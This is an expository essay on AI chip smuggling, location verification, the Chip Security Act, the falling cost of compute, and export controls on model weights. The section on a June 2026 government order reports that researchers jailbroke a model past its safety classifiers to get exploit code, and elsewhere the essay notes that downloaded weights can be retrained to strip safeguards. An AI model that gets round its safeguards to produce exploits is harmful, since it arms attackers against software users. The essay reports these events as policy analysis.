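In an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) gave two reasons why smuggling is easy. First, American companies design most AI chips sold abroad, but other companies make them in other countries, where US law enforcement has difficulty detecting or stopping diversion. Second, chip designers often don't sell directly to the user. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, any of whom could send it to China.

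BIS looks for smuggling using trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' own reports of violations, and inspections abroad. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers that the agency has no reliable way of knowing where a chip ends up after its first export (*Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*). *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) contrasts the agency's small budget with the hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips involved in four federal prosecutions since 2025. In all four cases, the chips took much the same route through shell companies.

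Other cases are larger. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro, an American server manufacturer, with smuggling AI servers to China. A Bangkok company in that case reportedly received servers worth at least $2.5 billion. Grunewald points out that the servers would have needed over 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, and that Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total. In Singapore, the head of Aperia, one of Nvidia's official partners, has pleaded not guilty to running a smuggling operation. Most of the cases Grunewald describes involve a little-known company that buys far more chips than it has any clear use for.

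*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers to trace three likely routes, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of smuggling, but on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

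It can be hard to find out where the chips are, even with an obvious suspect. Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of its 136,000 chips. Two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited denied having any of Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips after visiting more warehouses, but it has not said how many it found there. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

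Chip smuggling involves far fewer people than the millions who shared music files, because a smuggler needs millions of dollars, a supplier and a warehouse. Prosecutors could probably handle every large smuggling ring if they could find them all, so better information about where the chips are would help more than additional prosecutors.

### Estimating how many

According to one estimate that CSET cites, smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Those chips would provide as much compute as one or two of the leading AI supercomputers had in early 2026. At about $34,000 each, the average price of Megaspeed's imports, they would be worth about $15 billion.

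Such estimates start from a minimum. Indictments and journalists have revealed more than ten smuggling schemes, and researchers add up the chips involved. They then have to judge how much smuggling has gone undetected:

total = chips in known schemes / share of smuggling detected

Suppose the known schemes involved 100,000 chips. The total would be 200,000 if investigators had detected half of all smuggling, and a million if they had detected a tenth. The research group Epoch AI and the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, have built statistical models of the total, but Feldgoise stresses that nobody knows how many chips are smuggled undetected.

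Trade records provide a partial check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At $34,000 a chip, the $3.2 billion gap would represent roughly 95,000 chips, about a fifth of the estimated total. But two countries' customs records often differ for innocent reasons. For example, the importing country may record where goods were made, while the exporting country records only their first destination.

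Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute. A smuggled chip can't be copied the way an unlocked song can, so each one adds only its own computing power. The controls therefore still limit China's total, although much less than they were meant to.

### Locating a chip by timing its replies

Satellite navigation can't do the job, because its signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The main alternative is ping-based location verification. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip sends back a reply with a digital signature that proves its identity. The server measures how long this takes. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and they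 have to travel both ways, so

greatest possible distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds / 2

A chip that replies to a server within 5 milliseconds is at most 500 kilometres from it. If the server is in Singapore, the chip cannot be in Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

A fast reply proves that a chip is near the server, because the signal cannot travel faster than the cable allows. But many things can delay a reply, so the test cannot prove that a chip is far away. A chip that takes 30 milliseconds to respond may be in Hong Kong, or it may be next door to the server on a congested network. Regulators therefore need servers fairly close to where chips are supposed to be, and they have to treat a slow or missing reply as a reason to investigate, not as evidence of smuggling.

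At best, the method locates a chip to within about 20 miles (32 kilometres), according to a CSET figure in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to tell which country a chip is in, but not to tell which of two neighbouring data centres it is in. The method also can't show who is using the chip, so it doesn't help enforce the rule on renting.

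*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), found that software alone could verify chips' locations in the near future, at an estimated cost of under $1 million. The method would be less precise than satellite navigation but harder to spoof.

### Which methods work best

In September 2026, CSET published a more cautious study, *Tracking AI Chips*, by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. It assessed whether five types of method were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation, which includes satellite and ping-based methods. Only physical inspections and ping-based verification met all four criteria. All the others fell short on security.

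The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate how much physical inspections and ping-based verification would each cost and how many diverted chips each would detect. Physical inspections never detected more chips per dollar than ping-based verification. The ranking is therefore fairly robust to different assumptions about costs and smuggling, though a simulation can't show how real smugglers would respond. CSET still wants inspectors, because someone has to visit the site when a chip doesn't answer a ping.

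Location checks would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but Feldgoise says that nobody can know how much smuggling they would deter. The study says that the methods have "significant shortcomings" which have received too little attention, and that the cost would be "feasible but non-trivial". It recommends that companies choose their own method at first, and that BIS decide after a trial period whether to require a particular one. It also recommends that a single body track where every chip is supposed to be, even after several resales, and that an independent organisation certified by BIS run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest.

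Nvidia's own system falls short of this. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) based outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, which reports a chip's identity and location. Customers can show the results to BIS auditors. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, less than a quarter of the estimated number smuggled in two years. Nvidia did not say when the requirement would start or what would happen to customers who refused. It also profits from selling the chips it checks. According to Voltgrid News, the signed reports work only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, which excludes the H200.

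### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make location checks compulsory. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip sent abroad, so that officials could reliably tell whether someone had diverted it. The department could accept periodic audits at the buyer's site instead of pings. Rehman (2026) criticises this option in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* because an owner who expects the inspectors can move the chips beforehand.

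The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia seems to have been less doubtful in private. Its representatives told Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Foster said they never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine.

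Nvidia's decision to make foreign neoclouds use its own tool is stronger evidence of feasibility than Foster's recollection, since a company is unlikely to require something impossible of its customers. The House text also requires only techniques that are feasible when the Act becomes law. A better objection is that the checks may be easy to defeat. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, concedes in its paper *The Chip Security Act* that software checks are less secure than ones built into the hardware, which would need much more research. It replies that a smuggler supplying a large data centre would have to deceive the system about many thousands of chips at once. Tech Policy Press's *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that the plan doesn't match the way companies build, deploy and move chips.

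The bill was close to passing in early December 2026. In July its supporters had moved to attach it and two other measures against China to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for over 50 years. The Chinese government called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, became the last key lawmaker to agree (Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). One of the other two measures, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Congress had not yet voted on the final text.

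### Chips that report and chips that refuse to run

Nvidia has campaigned against the bill with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A kill switch would let someone disable a chip remotely. After Dual EC, it is reasonable to worry that an intruder might take over such access. Foreign customers might also avoid chips that the US government could turn off, as manufacturers expected them to avoid Clipper telephones.

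But the Act would only require chips to be traceable. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, quotes a clause under which the bill does not require any mechanism that might hinder a chip's operation, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. Someone who broke into a location system could learn roughly where chips were or falsify the records, but could not use the location check itself to shut down a data centre.

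In Lessig's scheme, a chip that reports its location helps the law to punish violations afterwards, but only if someone acts on the reports. American inspectors can't recover a chip from a data centre in China, but BIS can investigate the reseller and Nvidia can stop supplying it. A chip that won't run is itself a barrier, because it would be worthless to a smuggler even if BIS never investigated, provided that nobody broke the lock. However, as Nvidia warns, a fault or a stolen key could also disable lawful customers' computers.

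Engineers have proposed milder limits. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes hardware that could restrict how many AI chips an owner can connect to one another. A chip would still work but could not join an unauthorised supercomputer. Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would go further than the Chip Security Act by requiring a licence to operate an advanced AI chip.

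## How quickly a limit on computing power loses its hold

A limit on AI chips would weaken over time even if nobody smuggled any, because training a model of a given ability keeps getting cheaper. Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same result with fewer arithmetic operations, and better hardware performs more operations per dollar. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training a program to classify the images in a standard test with 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

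### What three years do to a threshold

Suppose a rule covers every model that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train. That is somewhat more than Epoch AI's rough estimate of 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, which OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released in August 2025. Suppose also that the number of operations needed for a given result falls threefold a year. After three years, a developer could match the original model with

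10²⁶ / 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations

and the rule would no longer apply. Hardware lowers the cost further. According to Pilz and colleagues, the number of operations that a dollar buys on AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, which is about 1.4 times a year. If that continues, the cost of a $100 million training run falls after three years to

$100 million / (3³ × 1.4³) ≈ $1.35 million

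This is the price of the final run only. Developers also pay for experiments, which often use more compute than the final run.

A limit on the number of chips weakens in the same way. The November 2026 rule on renting chips to Chinese companies applies from about 758 H200s. Performing 10²⁶ operations in 90 days takes about 32,500 H200s if each achieves 40 percent of its rated speed. If the computing needed for the same result falls threefold a year, 758 chips could produce that result in 90 days after a little under three and a half years of such declines. Officials could keep lowering the threshold, but it would cover more and more universities and ordinary businesses.

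### How fast the requirement falls

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates close to a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given result. Epoch AI found that this compute halves about every eight months, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that efficiency improves about fourfold a year. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) estimated a threefold yearly gain in *The Price of Progress*, but they derived it from the price of running models, so it is only indirect evidence about training.

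A newer estimate is much higher. In Epoch AI's February 2026 essay *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho gives a best guess of tenfold a year and an 80 percent chance that the true rate lies between twofold and fiftyfold. The table applies these rates to the same example, along with a low estimate of 1.6-fold a year from Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*. That low estimate excludes gains from better data. In every case, the table uses a hardware improvement rate of 1.4-fold a year.

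| Yearly fall in operations needed | Operations needed after three years | Cost after three years of a $100 million run | Time until the run costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | $8.9 million | 5.7 years |
| 2-fold | 1.25 × 10²⁵ | $4.6 million | 4.5 years |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | $1.35 million | 3.2 years |
| 10-fold | 10²³ | $36,000 | 1.7 years |
| 50-fold | 8 × 10²⁰ | $290 | 1.1 years |

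The time until the run costs $1 million therefore ranges from about one year to almost six. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), implies a time slightly shorter than the low end of that range. But nobody should expect to train such a model for $290 in three years. Ho doubts that even the tenfold annual rate can come from algorithms alone, since it would mean a millionfold gain over the six years between the language models GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Better training data probably explains much of the difference.

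The estimates vary so much partly because companies seldom disclose how much compute they use, and because models soon get nearly every question right on the tests used to compare them. Some of the efficiency gains also depend on the size of the training run. In one experiment that Ho describes, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that progress would have looked much slower if training runs had not been growing. A limit that stopped this growth might therefore lose its effect more slowly, although developers would keep the methods they already had.

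### Copying a model and running it

The rates above are for training a model from scratch. A developer can save some of that compute through distillation, training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. In an early case, DistilBERT kept 97 percent of the stronger model's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute. The savings are smaller for a model that has to be good at many things. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that distillation can reduce compute several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

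Smaller copies lose more of the original's ability. R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored 79.8 percent on a mathematics competition. A copy with 32 billion weights scored 72.6 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 percent. A developer making a copy needs access to the stronger model, which its owner can restrict. But a limit on the developer's chips does little to prevent distillation, because the most expensive computation has already taken place in someone else's data centre.

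Running a finished model is a separate cost, and it is also falling. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given test score falls by a factor of 13 each year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

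That figure does not show what it would cost someone else to train a model like Luna. Developers often use extra compute in training to make the finished model smaller and cheaper to run. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, as of August 2025 recent open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, had been trained on 20 times more data for their size than a standard formula for saving training compute recommends.

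### Why a limit buys time

Cheaper training helps the richest developers as well as everyone else. Pilz and colleagues identify two effects of rising efficiency. The access effect lowers the cost of a given capability, so more people can reach it. The performance effect increases the capability a given budget buys, so the biggest spenders reach new levels first.

Suppose a capability first appears in a $1 billion training run, and the cost of reproducing it falls by a factor of 4.2 each year (3 from algorithms and data, 1.4 from hardware). A company with $100 million can reproduce it after 1.6 years, and a university with $1 million after 4.8 years. By then, a leader still spending $1 billion gets what $1 trillion would have bought at the start. Leaders are also spending more. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in all of 2023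 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

The leaders' advantage matters less once a model is good enough for the job. Programs could read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy by the early 2000s, so a more accurate program is of little use. Likewise, once a model skilled enough to break into a hospital's computers becomes cheap, criminals benefit even if leading companies have something better by then. Those companies may be able to find and repair the flaws first with their better models. Pilz and colleagues warn that this may not work in biology, where curing a disease may be much harder than designing one.

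The delay that a compute limit causes depends on how far it holds followers back. If their compute stays fixed at a fraction of what the leader used,

delay in years = log(leader's compute / followers' compute) / log(yearly fall in operations needed)

Followers with a tenth of the leader's compute catch up with its present model after 2.1 years if the compute needed to match that model falls threefold a year, and after one year if it falls tenfold. Cutting the followers' compute to a hundredth of the leader's only doubles the delay. This is why Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing the largest developers can address the most severe risks "at least for a time".

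Followers have recently caught up faster than the formula predicts. In January 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which scores 148 on Epoch AI's index of general ability. GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scores 150, and Epoch AI estimates that it took about 11 times as much compute to train. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, and Moonshot may have saved compute by distilling other companies' models, as Anthropic has alleged. The gap between the models may also be larger in practical use than on the index.

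### How far behind open models are

Epoch AI estimated that from January to late May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. On a stricter test, it put the lag at six months. It had earlier found an average lag of three months from January 2023 to October 2025.

The real gap between open and closed models is probably larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them for the public ones, and companies with closed models don't always release their best ones. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

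Results on hacking are similar. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, performed like closed models from four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the institute had measured a lag of six to ten months. In October 2026 Epoch AI put the lag of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, at six to seven months. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models" at hacking.

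Many of these models need a server with several expensive chips, but smaller ones run on a home computer's graphics card. In 2025, the best of these smaller models were a year or less behind the leading models, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*.

### What still takes a lot of chips

Anyone who wants to serve millions of customers, or run thousands of AI agents at once, still needs many chips. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion. A country with few chips can have the same model as its rival and still get far less work out of it. The Huawei data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Chip controls can therefore limit how widely China uses AI even after Chinese companies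 match a particular American model.

This is less reassuring when a few copies of a model are enough to cause harm. AISI let models attack a simulated corporate network and calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a long attempt would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A thousand attempts with the cheaper model would therefore cost about $1,200. Neither model completed the attack, but a later model that could complete it would probably not cost much more to run.

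New training methods may also raise compute needs. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task repeatedly, and the developer adjusts its weights to favour whatever worked. Epoch AI expects that companies with little compute will still have to do this themselves at scale, because distillation alone is unlikely to teach a model to reason well in many different settings. Leading companies also publish less about their methods than they used to, so others may have to rediscover them. Both the extra compute and the secrecy would lengthen the time other companies take to catch up, but they don't increase the compute needed to reproduce older capabilities.

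### How many developers are too many

When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it had the highest score on Epoch AI's index, about 147. By late May 2026, at least eight developers, five American and three Chinese, had a model that scored as high, and others had models that scored slightly lower. Fortune (2026) reported that Meituan, a Chinese food delivery company, had matched American models from February 2026 and said it had used only Chinese chips.

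A government agency can keep track of 80 companies. People who say that diffusion makes enforcement impractical mean that the capability has become so cheap that far more people can afford it than an agency could investigate. Suppose that 10 organisations can pay $100 million for a training run, 1,000 can pay $1 million and 100,000 can pay $10,000, and that the agency can investigate 100 a year. It can check everyone at the first price, a tenth of them at the second and one in a thousand at the third. The cost falls from $100 million to $10,000 in 6.4 years if the computing power needed falls threefold a year, and in 3.5 years if it falls tenfold. The numbers of organisations are invented, but the agency has the same problem as the ticket-writer in Kleiman's example.

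That calculation assumes everyone trains their own model. If one of the eight developers publishes its weights, everyone else can skip the training and pay only for the hardware to run the model. At the lags measured in 2026, models with published weights reach a given level about half a year after a closed model first does. Even at the fastest rate in the table, the cost of training would take more than a year to fall from $100 million to $1 million.

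## Controls on model weights, 2019 to 2026

For years, AI developers decided for themselves whether to publish a model's weights. Some held them back for fear of misuse, though most of those developers also wanted to charge for access. In January 2025 the US government issued a rule on exporting weights but never enforced it. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using two of the company's models. Anthropic complied within hours, and the order lasted 18 days.

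### GPT-2 and staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights that wrote unusually fluent text. AI researchers normally published their models, but OpenAI said it would hold back the full version because people might use it to produce fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. It released the model in stages, starting with a version with 124 million weights in February, followed by versions with 355 million in May and 774 million in August, and the full model in November.

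The pauses gave researchers time to look for misuse and to build software that could recognise the model's writing. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This doesn't show the delay prevented misuse, since few people may have wanted to misuse GPT-2. The delay was also shorter than OpenAI had planned, because in August two graduate students from Brown University published their own copy of the full model, which they had trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing.

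OpenAI never published the weights of its next model, GPT-3, and instead sold access to it from 2020. By then OpenAI had reason to keep weights secret out of both caution and profit, so it is hard to tell how much of its restraint came from a norm.

### The LLaMA leak

Meta tried a compromise in February 2023 with LLaMA, a family of four models with up to 65 billion weights. The company gave the weights to researchers who applied for them and accepted a licence that ruled out commercial use. About a week later, somebody posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and people began to share the files over BitTorrent. Together, the four models took up about 235 gigabytes, small enough to fit on a cheap hard disk.

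Meta sent takedown notices to websites, but it could not remove the copies people already had. Within weeks, programmers were running the smallest model on laptops, and researchers at Stanford had adapted it, for less than $600, to follow instructions.

A licence like Meta's has to work for every recipient. Suppose a company sends weights to 1,000 researchers, and each has a 99.9 percent chance of keeping them private. The chance that nobody leaks them is

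0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37 percent

In July 2023 Meta published Llama 2, the successor to LLaMA, for anyone to download, and let most businesses use it. The leak may have made this decision easier, but Meta also had a commercial reason. It earned its money from advertising, so it lost little by giving away what its rivals sold. Developers later built at least 100,000 models on the Llama series, according to Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race*.

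### Voluntary policies and competition

Several companies have since written down when they would withhold a model, though no agency has enforced these promises. Anthropic promised in 2023 to guard its weights more closely as its models became more dangerous. Meta said in its 2025 Frontier AI Framework that it might not release a model if it judged the risk too high.

Companies that sell access to their models would keep the weights private anyway, so their secrecy is weak evidence of conscience. A company that used to publish weights and stopped because of the danger would be better evidence. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, an essay on national AI projects, quotes an assessment that a Meta model "in its current form is not suitable for open sourcing", and mentions a "high risk" threshold. Meta could be such a company, although a company that had decided to start charging for its models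 would also stop publishing them.

Competition weakened the norm. A developer that trails the leaders can win users and attention by publishing its weights, and one such developer is enough to supply everyone. In January 2025 DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which rivalled OpenAI's best public model at reasoning. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon said that the company needed a different approach to open source. That August OpenAI published the weights of a language model for the first time since GPT-2, after postponing the release for more safety tests.

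### The January 2025 rule on closed weights

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule is better known for its limits on chips, but it also required a licence to send the weights of some closed-weight models to any other country. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Even GPT-5 would probably have fallen below that threshold. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* confirms that the rule did not cover open-weight models of any size.

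*The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on LessWrong, criticises this exemption because it put most open-source development outside the controls. A developer could have escaped the rule by publishing its weights, which would have spread them further than any export. BIS reasoned that the benefits of open publication outweighed the risks for the time being. The rule did at least cover the weights that companies were keeping secret, which a licence could still protect.

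Including open models would also have been politically difficult. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill that covered them, but the bill met intense opposition and the governor vetoed it. Just Security's essay adds the practical objection that, to keep weights from particular foreigners, a developer would have to check the identity of everyone who downloaded them, and the model would no longer be open. Foreigners could still get the weights through theft or a middleman, as they did with chips.

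Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, according to Reason, a libertarian magazine. The Trump administration abandoned the rule two days before that deadline, so no company had to apply for a licence for its weights. Abandoning the rule probably made little difference to how closely companies guarded their weights, because losing the weights would mean losing their product.

*AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) argues that many controls on AI software would be ineffective, and that agencies have mostly declined to impose them for this reason. Officials in the 1990s could ignore foreign alternatives to American encryption, but under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 they must consider whether foreigners are developing the same technology, how a control would affect American development, and whether it would limit the technology's spread.

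### The order to Anthropic, June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both used the same underlying model, which was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic released Fable to the general public with strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations to help them defend computer systems.

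Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. The government learned of their report. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that required a licence before any foreign person could use either model. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees.

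Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company objected to the recall of a product it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

The Commerce Department had used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. It had often sent such letters to chip companies about specific Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented because it covered every foreigner in the world.

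The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts. David Sacks, the White House's former chief adviser on AI, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method was narrow and had revealed only minor flaws.

Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks and reported that all of them could write the same exploit, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But if it is right, the order denied foreigners an ability they could easily get elsewhere.

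The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick let certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos again. Fable remained unavailable. Officials restored the model with fewer safeguards first because they knew who would be using it. Around the same time, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to only about 20 organisations that the White House had approved, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*. OpenAI said this should not become the long-term default.

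On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes what the company had changed and promised:

- It trained a new classifier that blocks the reported jailbreak in over 99 percent of cases and passes the request to an older model. The classifier also stops more harmless coding requests than before.
- It will give the government earlier access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, so that officials can test them before release.
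- It will tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research.

*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) concludes that the reversal showed how hard the restriction was to sustain while similar models were available elsewhere. That may be part of the reason, but the government also obtained new safeguards and promises before the reversal. The government could enforce the order, since a single letter had cut off every user in the world. The order's weakness was that it applied to only one company. In the same month, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2, which an order to Anthropic could not restrict.

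### Is using a model an export?

A person who uses Fable over the internet receives its answers but not its weights. BIS said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that companies have relied on these opinions ever since. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give BIS power over remote use. This suggests that BIS did not already have that power.

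The letter also cited a regulation about military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter applied equally to people with no ties to those services, such as a Canadian accountant. Its other legal basis, the 2018 Act, was stronger because it lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The department still had to show that Anthropic was exporting something.

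The department could argue that access to Fable gives away some of the technology if a foreign company can train a copy on the model's answers, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this probably would not persuade a court. BIS has said that the mere possibility of access to a technology does not count as releasing it. Its rules also let companies share object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, with foreigners in the United States. An engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from object code, but the process is indirect and laborious, as distillation is.

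Rozenshtein suggests that some of a model's answers could be controlled technology, since export rules cover information needed to develop or use a controlled item. An essay in Just Security points out that plans for a missile guidance system are as dangerous in a chat window as in a leaked document. This reasoning would justify blocking particular answers, but the letter applied to the two models as a whole.

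No court decided the question. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order (The Next Web, 2026). It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The government could therefore send another company a similar letter. BIS took a safer legal route with its November rule on renting chips, which requires a licence to move a chip but not to use it remotely.

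### Are weights speech?

A licence for publishing weights would raise a constitutional question that the Anthropic order mostly avoided. People who think the First Amendment protects weights start from the *Junger* ruling on source code. They argue that weights are also information, which researchers publish so that others can check and extend their work. On this view, requiring researchers to ask officials first is a prior restraint, as in Bernstein's case. The rule would also restrict Americans, since a public website has no practical way to serve only them.

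The opposing argument is that judges protected source code because programmers read it to learn one another's ideas. Nobody can read billions of numbers that way, and most people download weights to run them. A court that followed *Junger* could hold that weights are speech and still uphold a narrow licensing requirement, on national security grounds, for models that can break into well-defended computers.

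In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections either way. The judges' objections in Bernstein's case suggest that these protections could be clear criteria for refusing a license, a deadline for officials to decide and a right to appeal to a court. In June, Anthropic similarly said that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law.

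The courts may not settle the constitutional question soon, because export rules often change before judges reach it. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit (2020) dismissed a challenge to licensing rules for technical speech about arms because the plaintiff no longer risked harm from them. In a lawsuit over computer files for 3-D printed guns, the government argued that the claims were moot because the State Department no longer regulated the files under its arms-export rules (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (2023)).

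### Why published weights are harder to control

A hosted model runs only on computers controlled by its developer or a cloud company working with it. Every request passes through those computers, so the developer can refuse a customer, add a filter overnight or switch the model off. In the swamping model, this means the government faces one potential violator, which has a known address and a lot to lose.

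Someone who has downloaded a model's weights needs nothing more from the developer. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) stresses that a developer cannot recall published weights and that users can get around the built-in safeguards by training the model further. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) pointed out that the developer also can't see what people do with the model.

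The government would have had almost no time to act if Anthropic had published its new model. The letter came three days after the release. A model with a trillion weights, stored at four bits each, takes up 500 gigabytes, and a connection that carries one gigabit a second can download it in

500 × 8 / 1 = 4,000 seconds, or about 67 minutes

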